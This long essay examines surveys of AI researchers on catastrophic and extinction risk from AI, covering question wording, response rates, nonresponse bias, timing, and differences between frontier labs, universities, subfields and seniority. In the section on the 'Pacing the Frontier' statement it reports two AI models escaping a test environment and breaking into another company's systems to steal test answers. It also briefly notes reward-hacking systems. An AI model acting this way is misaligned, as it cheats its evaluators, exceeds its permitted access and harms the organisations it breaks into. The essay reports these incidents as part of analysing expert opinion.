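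Katja Grace doubts that the 5% comes from respondents trying to express tiny probabilities in whole numbers. She points out in the AI Impacts FAQ (Grace 2025) that someone who believes the chance is one in a million, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many respondents also gave much higher numbers, which are hard to explain this way.

This is a good answer for people who have a tiny estimate, but not for people who have no estimate and pick a number that sounds sensible. The superforecasters in the tournament, who are used to working with small probabilities, gave a median of 0.38%, about 13 times lower than 5% but nowhere near a million times lower.

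### Do four similar answers settle the matter?

Grace's main reply to the charge of biased wording is that the finding is robust, because AI Impacts asked about outcomes as bad as extinction in four different ways and the median answer was always 5% or 10%.

This method can expose unreliable answers, as it did with forecasts of when machines will outperform people. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When it asked the same about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites this 69-year gap as evidence that wording strongly affects expert surveys. The form of the question also mattered, as it had in the GovAI survey. People who had to name a year gave dates about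 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied about 34. The extinction questions did not produce differences this large.

The four extinction questions all ask for a percentage, mention human extinction, and appear in the same survey about the future of AI. Three of them differ by only a few words. Comparing the answers can show the effect of adding a time limit, say, but not the effect of the features the questions share, which are what the critics object to. The answers could agree because those features bias all of them in the same way.

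The answers are also similar where they should differ. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by only 1.8 points, a difference small enough to be chance. Respondents' expecting nearly all the danger to come this century could explain that, but not why the narrower question about loss of control got higher answers, with a 3.2-point difference in means that is unlikely to be chance. Many respondents may have been reacting to the general idea of an AI catastrophe rather than to the exact outcome described, which would explain why questions with the same framing got similar answers.

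AI Impacts also notes that half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction. The same list included dangerous groups using AI to make engineered viruses, and a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe, so it was a less neutral introduction than that description suggests. Because AI Impacts chose at random who saw the list, and the anonymized answers are public, anyone could check whether the people who saw it gave different probabilities of an extremely bad outcome.

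The four questions make it unlikely that a single phrase produced the 5%. They can't show whether people would seem as worried if they weren't asked for the probability of extinction. A better test would be to give a random part of the same sample a question written by critics such as Dietterich or the UCL team.

Grace concedes that the question's wording leaves it unclear how much of the 5% refers to everyone dying rather than to disempowerment. Some respondents described other bad outcomes in their written comments, and Grace thinks the share for literal extinction may be low. Headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore probably overstate even the median answer.

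### The other formats have problems too

When a survey asks only for people's top worry, the answers don't show whether they have a serious second one. In the example of the ten researchers, the people at 10%, 10% and 20% might all rank extinction second, and the result would be the same as if they had never thought about it. The share who name extinction can also fall without anyone becoming less afraid of it. For example, a wave of deepfakes before an election could lead many people to name misinformation instead.

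Researchers can be concerned about a risk without naming it as their main worry. Few in the UCL team's survey named privacy, for example, but according to Tech Brew, most ticked it on a list of harms. Responsible AI UK overlooked this distinction when it published an article by a member of the team under a headline that asked whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answered, "Our survey suggests not".

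The AI Impacts survey provides some of the best evidence that the format matters, because 1,345 of its respondents also rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserves over the next 30 years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by an AI with badly set goals came seventh. So conference authors answer much like UCL's respondents when they compare worries, even though the same survey produced the 5% figure. But more than 30% thought even the lowest-rated scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern, so a low rank didn't mean few people were concerned.

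These ratings are also ambiguous. As Grace and colleagues point out, a scenario might seem concerning because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both. Someone might rate misinformation as more concerning than an AI catastrophe because misinformation is already happening, but still think the catastrophe would be far worse.

Agreement questions don't show how likely people think an outcome is. Suppose 36% of a group call a catastrophe plausible, and everyone takes "plausible" to mean a chance of at least 10%. If those who agree all put the chance at exactly 10% and everyone else puts it at zero, the group's average estimate is 3.6%. If those who agree are all certain of catastrophe and everyone else puts the chance just below 10%, the average is about 42%. Policymakers should react very differently to these two cases, but the survey result would be 36% in both.

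Some people also tend to agree with any statement a survey gives them. That probably didn't affect the language researchers much, because they were willing to reject statements. Only 17% agreed with Michael and colleagues' statement about scaling, for instance. A future survey could check for this effect by giving half the sample the opposite statement, that such a catastrophe is *not* plausible.

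The probability question, despite its faults, is the most useful of the three formats for finding out how much danger researchers see. If a survey publishes all the probabilities, readers can apply their own threshold for "plausible", but they can't work out probabilities from a count of people who agreed. The top-worry question is better for finding out what researchers think about without prompting. Neither question can replace the other, because people's biggest worry may not be the outcome they would consider worst.

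### A questionnaire that would settle it

We can't tell from existing surveys how much of the gap between 5%, 36% and 3% comes from wording, because the surveys also differ in who answered and when. For their survey at the Harvard event on AI risk, Kestin and Soares adapted the main AI Impacts question, but added the word "unimpeded" in brackets and offered ranges instead of a blank box. Their respondents gave far higher estimates than conference authors. Kestin and Soares list the changes in wording, the self-selected audience and more than two years of AI progress among the likely reasons, but we can't separate these effects using their data either.

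Putting all three kinds of question to one random sample of researchers in a single questionnaire could separate the effect of wording from other factors. Researchers would first answer UCL's open question about what worries them most, before any mention of extinction, and then give their second and third worries. Next, they would say whether they agree that a catastrophe is plausible and estimate its probability, with half answering these two questions in the opposite order. Finally, they would give the lowest probability at which they would call a catastrophe plausible.

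A random half of the sample would get the original wording of the agreement and probability questions, so their answers could be compared with the published figures. For the other half, both questions would describe the same outcome and deadline, such as human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control caused by AI before 2100. Comparing the two halves would show how much the answers depend on the outcome described, and comparing the answers within the second half would show how much they depend on whether the question asks for agreement or a probability.

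If the half with the original wording produced figures close to 5%, 36% and 3%, wording would be enough to explain the gap. If 12% of the sample named existential risk as their main worry, UCL's low figure would be due in good part to whom it surveyed, or to changes in opinion since 2024. With 1,000 people in each half, the margin of error would be about three percentage points for a result of 36% and one point for a result of 3%. AI Impacts had 2,778 respondents in 2023, so it could run this test by adding a few questions to its next survey.

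## Who answered, who did not, and when

A survey's results cover only the people who answered, however well its questions are worded. In each of the big surveys of AI researchers, at most one in five of those who could have taken part did. The surveys also took place in different years, while AI was changing quickly. Either fact could make the results of two surveys differ even if researchers don't disagree with each other.

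### Response rates on the same basis

Published response rates are hard to compare because each team counts differently, in a way that makes its own survey look better. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for the UCL survey, which includes everyone who started it, but only 5.3% of the people invited finished, and 4.3% ended up in the analysis. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace compares a 4% rate for UCL with 15% for AI Impacts, but the 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question and excludes email addresses that didn't work from the number of people invited.

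A fairer comparison counts everyone a team wrote to and looks at the same stage of each survey:

| Survey | People invited | Started | Completed | Answered the key question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2019 | 3,030 | 17% | not published | 12% (long-run outcomes) |
| Language researchers, 2022 | 6,323 eligible | not published | 5% | up to 5% (catastrophe) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 20,066 | 14% | 13% | 13% (long-run outcomes) |
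| UCL, 2024 | 99,516 | 7.6% | 5.3% | 3.7% (main worry) |

AI Impacts got about two and a half times as many completed surveys per person invited as UCL did. Payment probably explains much of the difference, since AI Impacts paid $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, while UCL paid nothing.

The language survey has no true response rate because Michael and colleagues advertised it openly, and nobody knows how many of the 6,323 eligible researchers heard of it. O'Donovan and colleagues put the response rate for the survey that Bao worked on at 8%, but don't define it.

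Response rates can also differ widely between groups within a sample. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gives a single response rate of 10% for Severin Field's mailing list, which combined NeurIPS authors with about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers from Field's fellowship. People who know the sender are presumably much more likely to reply than strangers.

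None of these rates is unusual. Grace and colleagues cite a review of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and predicts about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. But a survey with a normal response rate can still give biased results.

### How wrong could the 36% be?

Of the language researchers who took a side, 36% called a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible. But 95% of eligible researchers didn't take part. Without assumptions about their views, the share among all eligible researchers could be anywhere from about 2%, if every nonparticipant disagreed, to about 97%, if every one agreed.

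Neither extreme is believable, so it is more useful to ask how strong the bias would have to be to change the conclusion. Let *s* be the share who agree in the survey, and suppose that people who agree are *r* times as likely to respond as people who don't. The true share is then:

*s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*))

The formula shrinks the group that was too eager to respond. If people who agree are twice as likely to respond, the true share is 0.36 / (0.36 + 2 × 0.64), or 22%. If they are half as likely, it is 53%. The same formula works for the other surveys:

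| Result | Published | If the worried are twice as likely to respond | If they are half as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language researchers who call a catastrophe plausible | 36% | 22% | 53% |
| Conference authors who give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance | 58% | 41% | 73% |
| UCL respondents whose main worry is existential risk | 3.4% | 1.7% | 6.6% |

The UCL result is the most robust of the three to differences in who responded. People who worry most about existential risk would have to be only a fifth as likely to respond as everyone else for their true share to reach 15%. The AI Impacts majority disappears if worried authors are only about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest.

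When few people respond, a small difference in response rates is enough to produce a ratio of two. In the language survey, that ratio would mean that about 8.5% of the researchers who agree took part, compared with 4.2% of those who don't. If 80% of the eligible researchers had responded and 36% of the respondents had agreed, a ratio of two would have been impossible, because more than 100% of those who agree would have had to respond.

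A larger sample doesn't solve this problem, because the margin of error covers only chance variation in sampling, not differences in who chooses to answer. With 327 respondents, the margin of error around 36% is about five percentage points, and with ten times as many it would be less than two. But if people who agree are twice as likely to respond as people who don't, both surveys would come out around 36% when the truth is 22%.

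### Who was missing

Michael and colleagues compared respondents to the language survey with the 2021 membership of the Association for Computational Linguistics. People from the United States were overrepresented, making up 58% of respondents but 35% of members. People from Asia and the Pacific were underrepresented, at 8% of respondents and 26% of members, and China accounted for 3% of respondents and 9% of members. Students made up 35% of respondents and 53% of members, though they may also be rarer among people with two recent papers than among members in general.

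The team suspects that its recruitment caused much of the geographic skew. It wrote to the society's mailing list, but it also relied on Twitter, Slack groups and personal contacts. Four of its members handed out flyers and stickers at a conference in Dublin. The team also posted on WeChat to reach researchers in China, apparently without much success. It offered a $10 donation to charity as a reward for taking part.

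A skew like this has little effect on the overall figure unless opinions differ greatly between regions. If half of the respondents from Asia and the Pacific had called a catastrophe plausible, giving them their proper weight would raise the overall figure only from 36% to about 39%. The greater danger is that, within every region, people with strong opinions about AI were more likely to click on a link to a survey about controversies in their field.

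UCL invited researchers at random from a list of authors, which avoids the problem of personal networks, but it offered the survey only in English. Its respondents worked in 92 countries, with 25% in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China, which is probably well below China's share of AI research. Everyone on the list had published in English, so most could presumably read the questions, but writing about their worries in a second language would be harder.

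AI Impacts did the most to measure who was missing. For the 2023 survey, the team looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. The Grace and colleagues preprint reports how likely some groups were to respond, compared with the overall rate:

- people working in industry: 61% as likely
- women: 66%
- people with at least 1,000 citations: 69%
- people in Asia: 84%

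These gaps seem to have had little effect on the headline numbers. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but made up only about a tenth of either group. People who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so their absence would have made the sample slightly less worried than the target group. However, public records of where people work and how often they are cited don't show what they think about AI, so a survey could match its target group on every item in the list and still attract mostly worried people.

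### Did worried researchers flock to the survey?

The invitation from AI Impacts avoided mentioning risk, but it included the organizers' names and affiliations and a link to earlier surveys, so recipients who recognized them could have guessed the topic. In 2022, Grace tested invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and each version had a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. Grace admits that this was not a careful experiment, but if any of the logos had strongly attracted safety enthusiasts, the response rates would probably have differed.

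In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey answered nothing, and 95% of the rest finished. Only 73% finished the 2022 survey, so unconcerned people giving up partway could have skewed its results more.

Grace's best argument is that the median was still 5% among respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey to make a point about the subject.

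People with a particular interest in the subject made up 10.3% of respondents. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, removing them would lower the share of respondents who did so only from 58% to 53%.

Some researchers decline to answer because they think such surveys are misguided. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom first published in 2016, quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Thomas Dietterich turned down the AI Impacts survey for a similar reason.

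Perhaps few people declined on principle. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link where they could say why. Only 12 used it, and two of them mentioned objections to what such research might lead to. Grace guesses that principled refusals could account for about 10% of nonrespondents, but doubts the share is that high. If it were, and all of these people gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, the 58% would again fall to about 53%. Also removing everyone who had a particular interest in the subject would lower it to about 48%.

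That combination is deliberately harsh, since any fair sample would include some of the enthusiasts. It suggests that selection is unlikely to have created the concern among conference authors, but could affect whether a majority or a large minority of them appear to share it.

### Chasing the people who didn't reply

The most direct way to measure nonresponse bias is to pick some nonrespondents at random and try much harder to get an answer from them. Müller and Bostrom attempted this with their 2012–2013 survey. They pressed 28 nonrespondents by personal email, explaining that their answers would help to measure bias, and three replied. According to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), none of the three expected human-level AI later than both the mean and the median of their group, which is mildly reassuring. But three people are too few to represent the others, and those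 who answer a polite email are probably not the ones who share Dreyfus's skepticism about AI.

Larger payments might work better, and Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50. Suppose a team invites 5,000 conference authors and 15% respond, 45% of whom give extinction at least a 10% chance. Without any assumptions about the rest, the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 92%. The team then picks 200 nonrespondents at random and offers each $500 to answer that one question. If 140 accept, and 30% of them give at least a 10% chance, the best estimate for the whole group becomes 32%. Whatever those who still refuse think, the true share should lie between about 25% and 50%, before allowing for sampling error. The extra payments would total $70,000, less than the roughly $100,000 that AI Impacts says it paid respondents in 2023.

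### When each survey took place

Some differences between surveys may really be differences between years:

| Date | Survey or event |
|---|---|
| September–October 2019 | GovAI survey (with a corrected version in March 2020) |
| March–April 2022 | Bao's survey of US scientists |
| May–June 2022 | Language survey |
| June–August 2022 | AI Impacts survey |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
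| October 2023 | AI Impacts survey |
| June–July 2024 | UCL survey |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases its first reasoning model, trained to work through problems step by step |
| 2026 | AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more |

In the summer of 2022, 36% of language researchers called an AI catastrophe plausible. Within weeks of that survey, AI Impacts ran its own, in which 48% of conference authors gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If "plausible" means a chance of at least 10%, the two groups were 12 points apart. The gap appears to be only 2 points if the language survey is compared with the 2023 survey of conference authors, where the figure was 38%.

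The fall from 48% to 38% also shows that worry doesn't simply rise as AI improves. But some of the fall may come from changes in who answered, because only 559 of the 738 respondents in 2022 got as far as answering this question.

In other cases, timing is a less likely explanation for differences between surveys. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, 2% in GovAI's 2019 survey, and 5% again in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Opinion would have had to fall and then recover for timing to explain these results, so the difference more likely comes from the wording or from who responded.

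Timing also makes it harder to compare specialists with other researchers. The median of 25% from the Summit on Existential Security dates from February 2026, more than two years after conference authors gave their 5%. Some of that gap could be due to advances in AI capabilities since 2023.

### Asking the same people again

When a survey is repeated with new respondents, its results can shift because people changed their minds or because the field's membership changed. A panel separates the two by returning to the same people. GovAI tried this in 2019 by contacting all 352 people who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Zhang and colleagues compared the forecasts of the 49 whose answers they could match. This group's date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2062 to 2076. The corresponding dates for the full 2016 sample and the new 2019 sample were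 almost the same, at 2058 and 2060.

Taken at face value, this means experienced researchers had become more cautious while newcomers kept the average steady. But with only 49 people, the shift could easily be chance. The new sample also answered a question about slightly less capable machines. And only 84 of the 352 had replied, so nonresponse was a problem for the panel too.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as if it were the probability of that scenario. The institute corrected its report after criticism, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*.

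A panel of ordinary conference authors would need a random starting sample, good pay to keep people from dropping out, and a well-paid follow-up survey of those who declined to join. It would also need new members every year, because a panel recruited in 2023 would contain nobody who joined the field afterwards. Comparing long-standing and new members would then show whether average estimates of risk rose because people changed their minds, perhaps after using capable agents, or because those entering the field were more worried.

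## Universities, companies and frontier labs

A researcher's employer could make them more or less worried about catastrophic risk. Someone paid to build AI has reasons to believe it is safe, but may also know more about how powerful it is becoming. Existing surveys can partly test this for industry in general, but they provide much less evidence about frontier labs, the few companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

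### Industry as a whole

Conference authors in universities and in industry gave the same median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment in 2023, 5%. On the broader question of how advanced AI will turn out, Grace and colleagues found that industry was slightly more hopeful:

| Long-run outcome | Median, universities | Median, industry |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 12.75% |
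| On balance good | 25% | 30% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

The two groups differ only in how much good they expect. But comparing medians can hide a difference in concern, especially when many people answer in round numbers. If 30% of one group and 45% of another gave extinction at least a 10% chance, both could have a median of 5%. So these results rule out a large gap between universities and industry, but there could still be a modest one.

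In the 2024 UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This might mean that they see less danger, or only that they have a lower opinion of public debate. Similar shares in every sector agreed that most people do not understand AI's potential risks, so company researchers did not have a lower opinion of the public's knowledge.

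Their main worries also differed slightly. Company researchers were more likely than university researchers to name hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), and less likely to name damage to the environment (almost none against 2%). Similar shares of both groups named existential risk, according to team member Ananya Karanam's article for Responsible AI UK.

In both surveys, "industry" includes people who train the largest models at OpenAI and people who detect fraud for banks. The second kind of job is far more common, so frontier lab staff could be twice as worried as everyone else in the category, or half as worried, and barely change its average.

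### Twenty-five interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about lab staff. Severin Field, who had earlier surveyed AI experts on existential risk, interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs and four used to work at one. Nine were at universities, three elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

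The interviews were about AI that can do AI research. Such a system could help design a better successor, which could design a better one still, and so on. If each step came faster than the last, this would become what researchers call an intelligence explosion, and people might lose the ability to understand or control the new systems.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Since only five did not, at least four of the nine academics must have been among the 20, so the view was not limited to the labs. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that faster progress would make every other danger worse. In 17 interviews, people worried that AI would develop faster than institutions could adapt. Six interviewees mentioned concentration of power, and six mentioned people losing their jobs or their relevance.

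The two groups disagreed more about how likely this is. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path from today's coding tools to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles, such as AI's inability to come up with really original ideas. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but several others, mostly academics, weren't very concerned about it. Lab staff also disagreed with each other. One expected gradual change and thought people were wrong to imagine that self-improvement would suddenly start working one day.

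All the interviewees at frontier labs said that their colleagues regularly talked about catastrophic risk from AI and that their employers encouraged this. Academics had often given it little thought, and one doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers ever think about it.

These results help explain how people at labs and universities reason, but they give a poor estimate of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of them because they had published on self-improving AI or attended workshops on related topics. Ten of the 25 people interviewed came through recommendations or through contacts from an AI safety training program, which also funded the study. The team looked for people who disagreed, which is sensible for interviews but makes the proportions hard to interpret. Field developed the themes alone, and Anthropic's AI model Claude sorted people's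 overall positions into categories.

Academics in general may be less dismissive than the ones Field met. In 2023, AI Impacts asked roughly 300 conference authors, many of whom work at universities, how likely automated research was to make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was "about even chance".

Nobody in the study had to estimate the probability of extinction, so it can't show whether lab staff would give more than 5%.

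### "Pacing the Frontier"

Far more lab staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,171 signatures soon after it came out and later reached 1,386. The signatories want the US government to support international work on how to slow automated AI development if necessary, including the technology and rules this would require. They warn of "a real risk" that AI's capabilities will soon outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and say that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

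Many of the signatories are very senior. They include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and several of its other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, so many of the signatories were not defying their employer by signing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

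The timing probably also helped. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the statement followed a serious security breach. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Some people may have signed because of the breach, but Field's interviews show that some lab researchers were already worried about automated research almost a year earlier.

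The statement's wording was mild enough for people with very different views to sign. It does not mention extinction, which lab leaders had named in a 2023 statement, and it does not call for a slowdown now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the disagreement among some signatories. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately pacing AI might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the statement that the world is in "a deadly race" and must slow down to survive.

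### What share of staff is that?

It is tempting to divide the signatures by the number of people the labs employ. The researcher Andrew Trask did this on the day the statement came out, using headcounts from LinkedIn. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces the results:

| Employer | Share who signed | Signatures | Staff, to the nearest hundred |
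|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The figure for Google shows how much such shares depend on the headcount used. The signatories listed under Google include people outside DeepMind, such as a security officer at Google Cloud, but the 1.9% figure is based on a headcount far too small to cover the whole company. Google's parent company, Alphabet, employed nearly 200,000 people in 2025, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Dividing by that number gives 0.1%.

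Many of the signatories aren't researchers. A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from 28 July has 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous, and the job titles include a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. Many people gave no job title, so nobody can count the researchers. The share of a lab's staff who signed also doesn't show what share of its researchers did. For example, if 500 of a lab's 5,000 staff signed, including 300 of its 1,000 researchers, that would be 10% of staff but 30% of researchers.

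The main problem is that nobody knows who was asked to sign, and even perfect headcounts would not solve it. Someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, but may also have been on holiday, disliked petitions, feared trouble at work or wanted something stronger. Mowshowitz thinks the organizers concentrated on senior people. Unlike a survey, a petition records only support, so the signatures are best treated as a minimum. If the headcount is about right, roughly one in ten Anthropic employees signed, and the share who agreed with the statement could be anything from a little above that to nearly everyone.

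Nobody seems to have published a survey of frontier lab staff that starts from a known list of employees, though one could provide much better evidence than the existing surveys. Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey included people at OpenAI, but only those working on long-term AI risk. AI Impacts surveys lab researchers who publish at conferences, but reports their answers together with those of other industry researchers.

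A survey team could sample lab staff without getting staff lists from the labs, because technical reports on new models sometimes name everyone who worked on them. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, has more than 200 authors. The team could draw names at random from several such reports, pay participants well and promise anonymity. It would miss recent hires, but it would know whom it had missed. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, suggests that a US government center could regularly interview lab researchers anonymously to learn what they expect, separately from what their companies say in public.

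### Why lab staff might think differently

Field's interviewees offered three explanations for the gap between labs and universities: lab staff see progress up close, believers in the technology choose to work at labs, and companies have reasons to exaggerate what they are building. Lab staff also have a reason to play down harm, since their pay and often their shares depend on the company doing well. That would make them seem less worried than they are. Each explanation predicts something different about when people's stated concern should change:

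| Explanation | During the first year at a lab | If answers become anonymous | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff see unreleased systems | Rises | Stays the same | Stays the same at first |
| Worried people join labs | Already high on the first day | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Employers gain from seeming powerful | May rise | Falls | Falls |
| Staff gain from playing down harm | May fall | Rises | Rises |

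If seeing unreleased systems raises concern, people who use those systems should also be more concerned than colleagues at the same lab who don't, and academics should catch up once the systems are public. One sign that academics are catching up is that, according to Field, the machine learning conference ICLR held a workshop on self-improving AI in 2026. But one interviewee who had worked at a lab put less weight on secret models than on having watched one confident objection after another turn out to be false. Academics could have seen much of that in the models that labs released.

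O'Donovan and colleagues, however, cite sociology research suggesting that the people closest to a technology are usually less certain about it than people one step removed, because they know its flaws. That doesn't fit the lab researchers Field interviewed, most of whom thought the path to automated research was clear. The four former lab researchers had mixed views, but four is too few to show whether leaving a lab changes someone's mind.

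The signatures offer some support for the idea that worried people join particular labs. Anthropic presents itself as a company focused on safety, and its staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. But signing may also have been easier at Anthropic, because the chief executive and several other founders had signed. Surveying people when they accept a job offer, and again a year later, would show how much of their concern they had brought with them.

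Exaggeration by employers is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it is reasonable to suspect, since a company that warns of world-changing AI is also advertising its product. Field's interviewees were anonymous and had little to gain from impressing investors, and nearly a quarter of the signatures on the July list were anonymous too. Company researchers in the UCL survey were also more likely than academics to complain about hype. However, people answering anonymously may still have sincerely come to believe their employer's marketing. Asking them again a few years after they leave and sell their shares would be a better test.

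The evidence that staff play down harm is weaker still. The UCL finding that company researchers think the public worries too much is consistent with staff playing down harm. But 43% of industry researchers in the UCL study said AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work, as did 47% of academics. Such a rule would be expensive for many AI companies, so the gap should have been much wider if people's answers closely followed their employers' interests. However, most of these people probably didn't work at frontier labs, where the financial stakes are higher.

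People who leave labs sometimes speak more bluntly. Jacob Coxon signed the July statement as an Anthropic employee and resigned in September, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives (Fortune, 2026). People who leave for a better salary rarely publish a warning, so the departures that make the news are a very biased sample. A fair test would survey everyone who left a lab in a given year and compare their answers with those of people who stayed.

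University researchers have their own reasons not to be candid. One of Field's interviewees said that academics who bring up an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another thought academics feared losing funding. If they are right, some of the gap between labs and universities may reflect what people feel able to say. Any comparison of public and anonymous answers should therefore include universities as well as labs.

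## Differences by subfield, seniority, gender and country

Employers are only one source of difference between AI researchers. If most of the worried researchers were young, or worked on language models, an average for the whole field would hide that. Several teams collected enough information about their respondents to look for such patterns. They found a few, but most are based on small groups, and some disappear when the question changes slightly.

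### How chance makes groups look different

A survey with few respondents per subfield can show large differences between subfields where none exist. If 36% of the researchers in each of 20 subfields consider an AI catastrophe plausible, and the survey covers 25 people per subfield, each result has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so anything from 17% to 55% would be unsurprising. The highest of the 20 results would typically be about 54% and the lowest about 18%. A journalist could then mistakenly report that researchers in one subfield are three times as likely as those in another to consider a catastrophe plausible.

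A difference between groups can pass a test of statistical significance by chance. At the usual threshold, each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the groups don't really differ, so 20 independent comparisons of this kind have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one. Analysts can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when they make more comparisons. Zhang and colleagues did so for the GovAI survey, but many published breakdowns have no such correction.

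### Subfield

Nobody seems to have asked large, comparable samples of language, vision, robotics and theory researchers the same question about catastrophe. Comparing the 36% of language researchers who called a catastrophe plausible with the AI Impacts results doesn't show the effect of subfield, because the two surveys also differ in their questions and recruitment. The groups also overlap, because many language researchers publish at NeurIPS or AAAI and so count as conference authors too.

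AI Impacts may already have the data for a proper comparison of subfields. It asked authors from across the field the same questions, and Grace and colleagues also asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest. Grace and colleagues don't report the extinction answers by area, but the anonymized data are public. Even this sample could reveal only large differences. If 100 vision researchers had answered the main extinction question, the margin of error for the share giving at least a 10% chance would be about ten percentage points.

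Michael and colleagues asked language researchers to tick every subfield they had recently worked in, then looked for correlations between personal characteristics and opinions. None of the ten strongest correlations involved a subfield or a career stage. The tenth was only 0.19, so subfield can't be strongly linked to answers about catastrophe, but it could still matter somewhat. For a subfield as common as machine translation, which about a quarter of respondents ticked, a correlation just under 0.19 would mean a gap of roughly 20 percentage points between its members and everyone else.

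Vael Gates's interviews from early 2022 come closest to a direct comparison of subfields, because Gates put the same arguments to researchers in many of them. One argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. About 70% of the reinforcement learning researchers accepted it at some point in the conversation, compared with 43% of those in computer vision and 42% of those in language. A plausible reason is that people in reinforcement learning train systems by rewarding them, and often see a system find a way to collect the reward without doing the task.

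However, chance could explain the gaps, since there were only about 20 people each in reinforcement learning and vision, and about a dozen in language. The results also depend on how people are sorted into subfields. Among deep learning researchers, 55% rejected the argument when interviewees were sorted by what they said they worked on, but 65% accepted it when they were sorted by their websites and Google Scholar profiles.

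### Seniority

Public arguments about AI risk often focus on a few famous researchers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have warned of catastrophe, while Yann LeCun thinks such fears are misguided. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* starts from this sort of disagreement between prominent researchers.

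The views of a few famous researchers are poor evidence of what senior researchers think in general, because each side can easily find some who agree with it. If 56% of 1,000 highly cited scientists saw a serious risk, one side could list 560 supporters and the other 440.

Grace and colleagues offer something better, the share of conference authors at different levels of seniority who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance:

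| Group | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

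Worry varies little with citation count. The most cited authors are almost exactly as worried as the whole sample, which counts against the idea that either worry or calm is a sign of inexperience. The citation groups overlap, since anyone with 10,000 citations also has at least 100.

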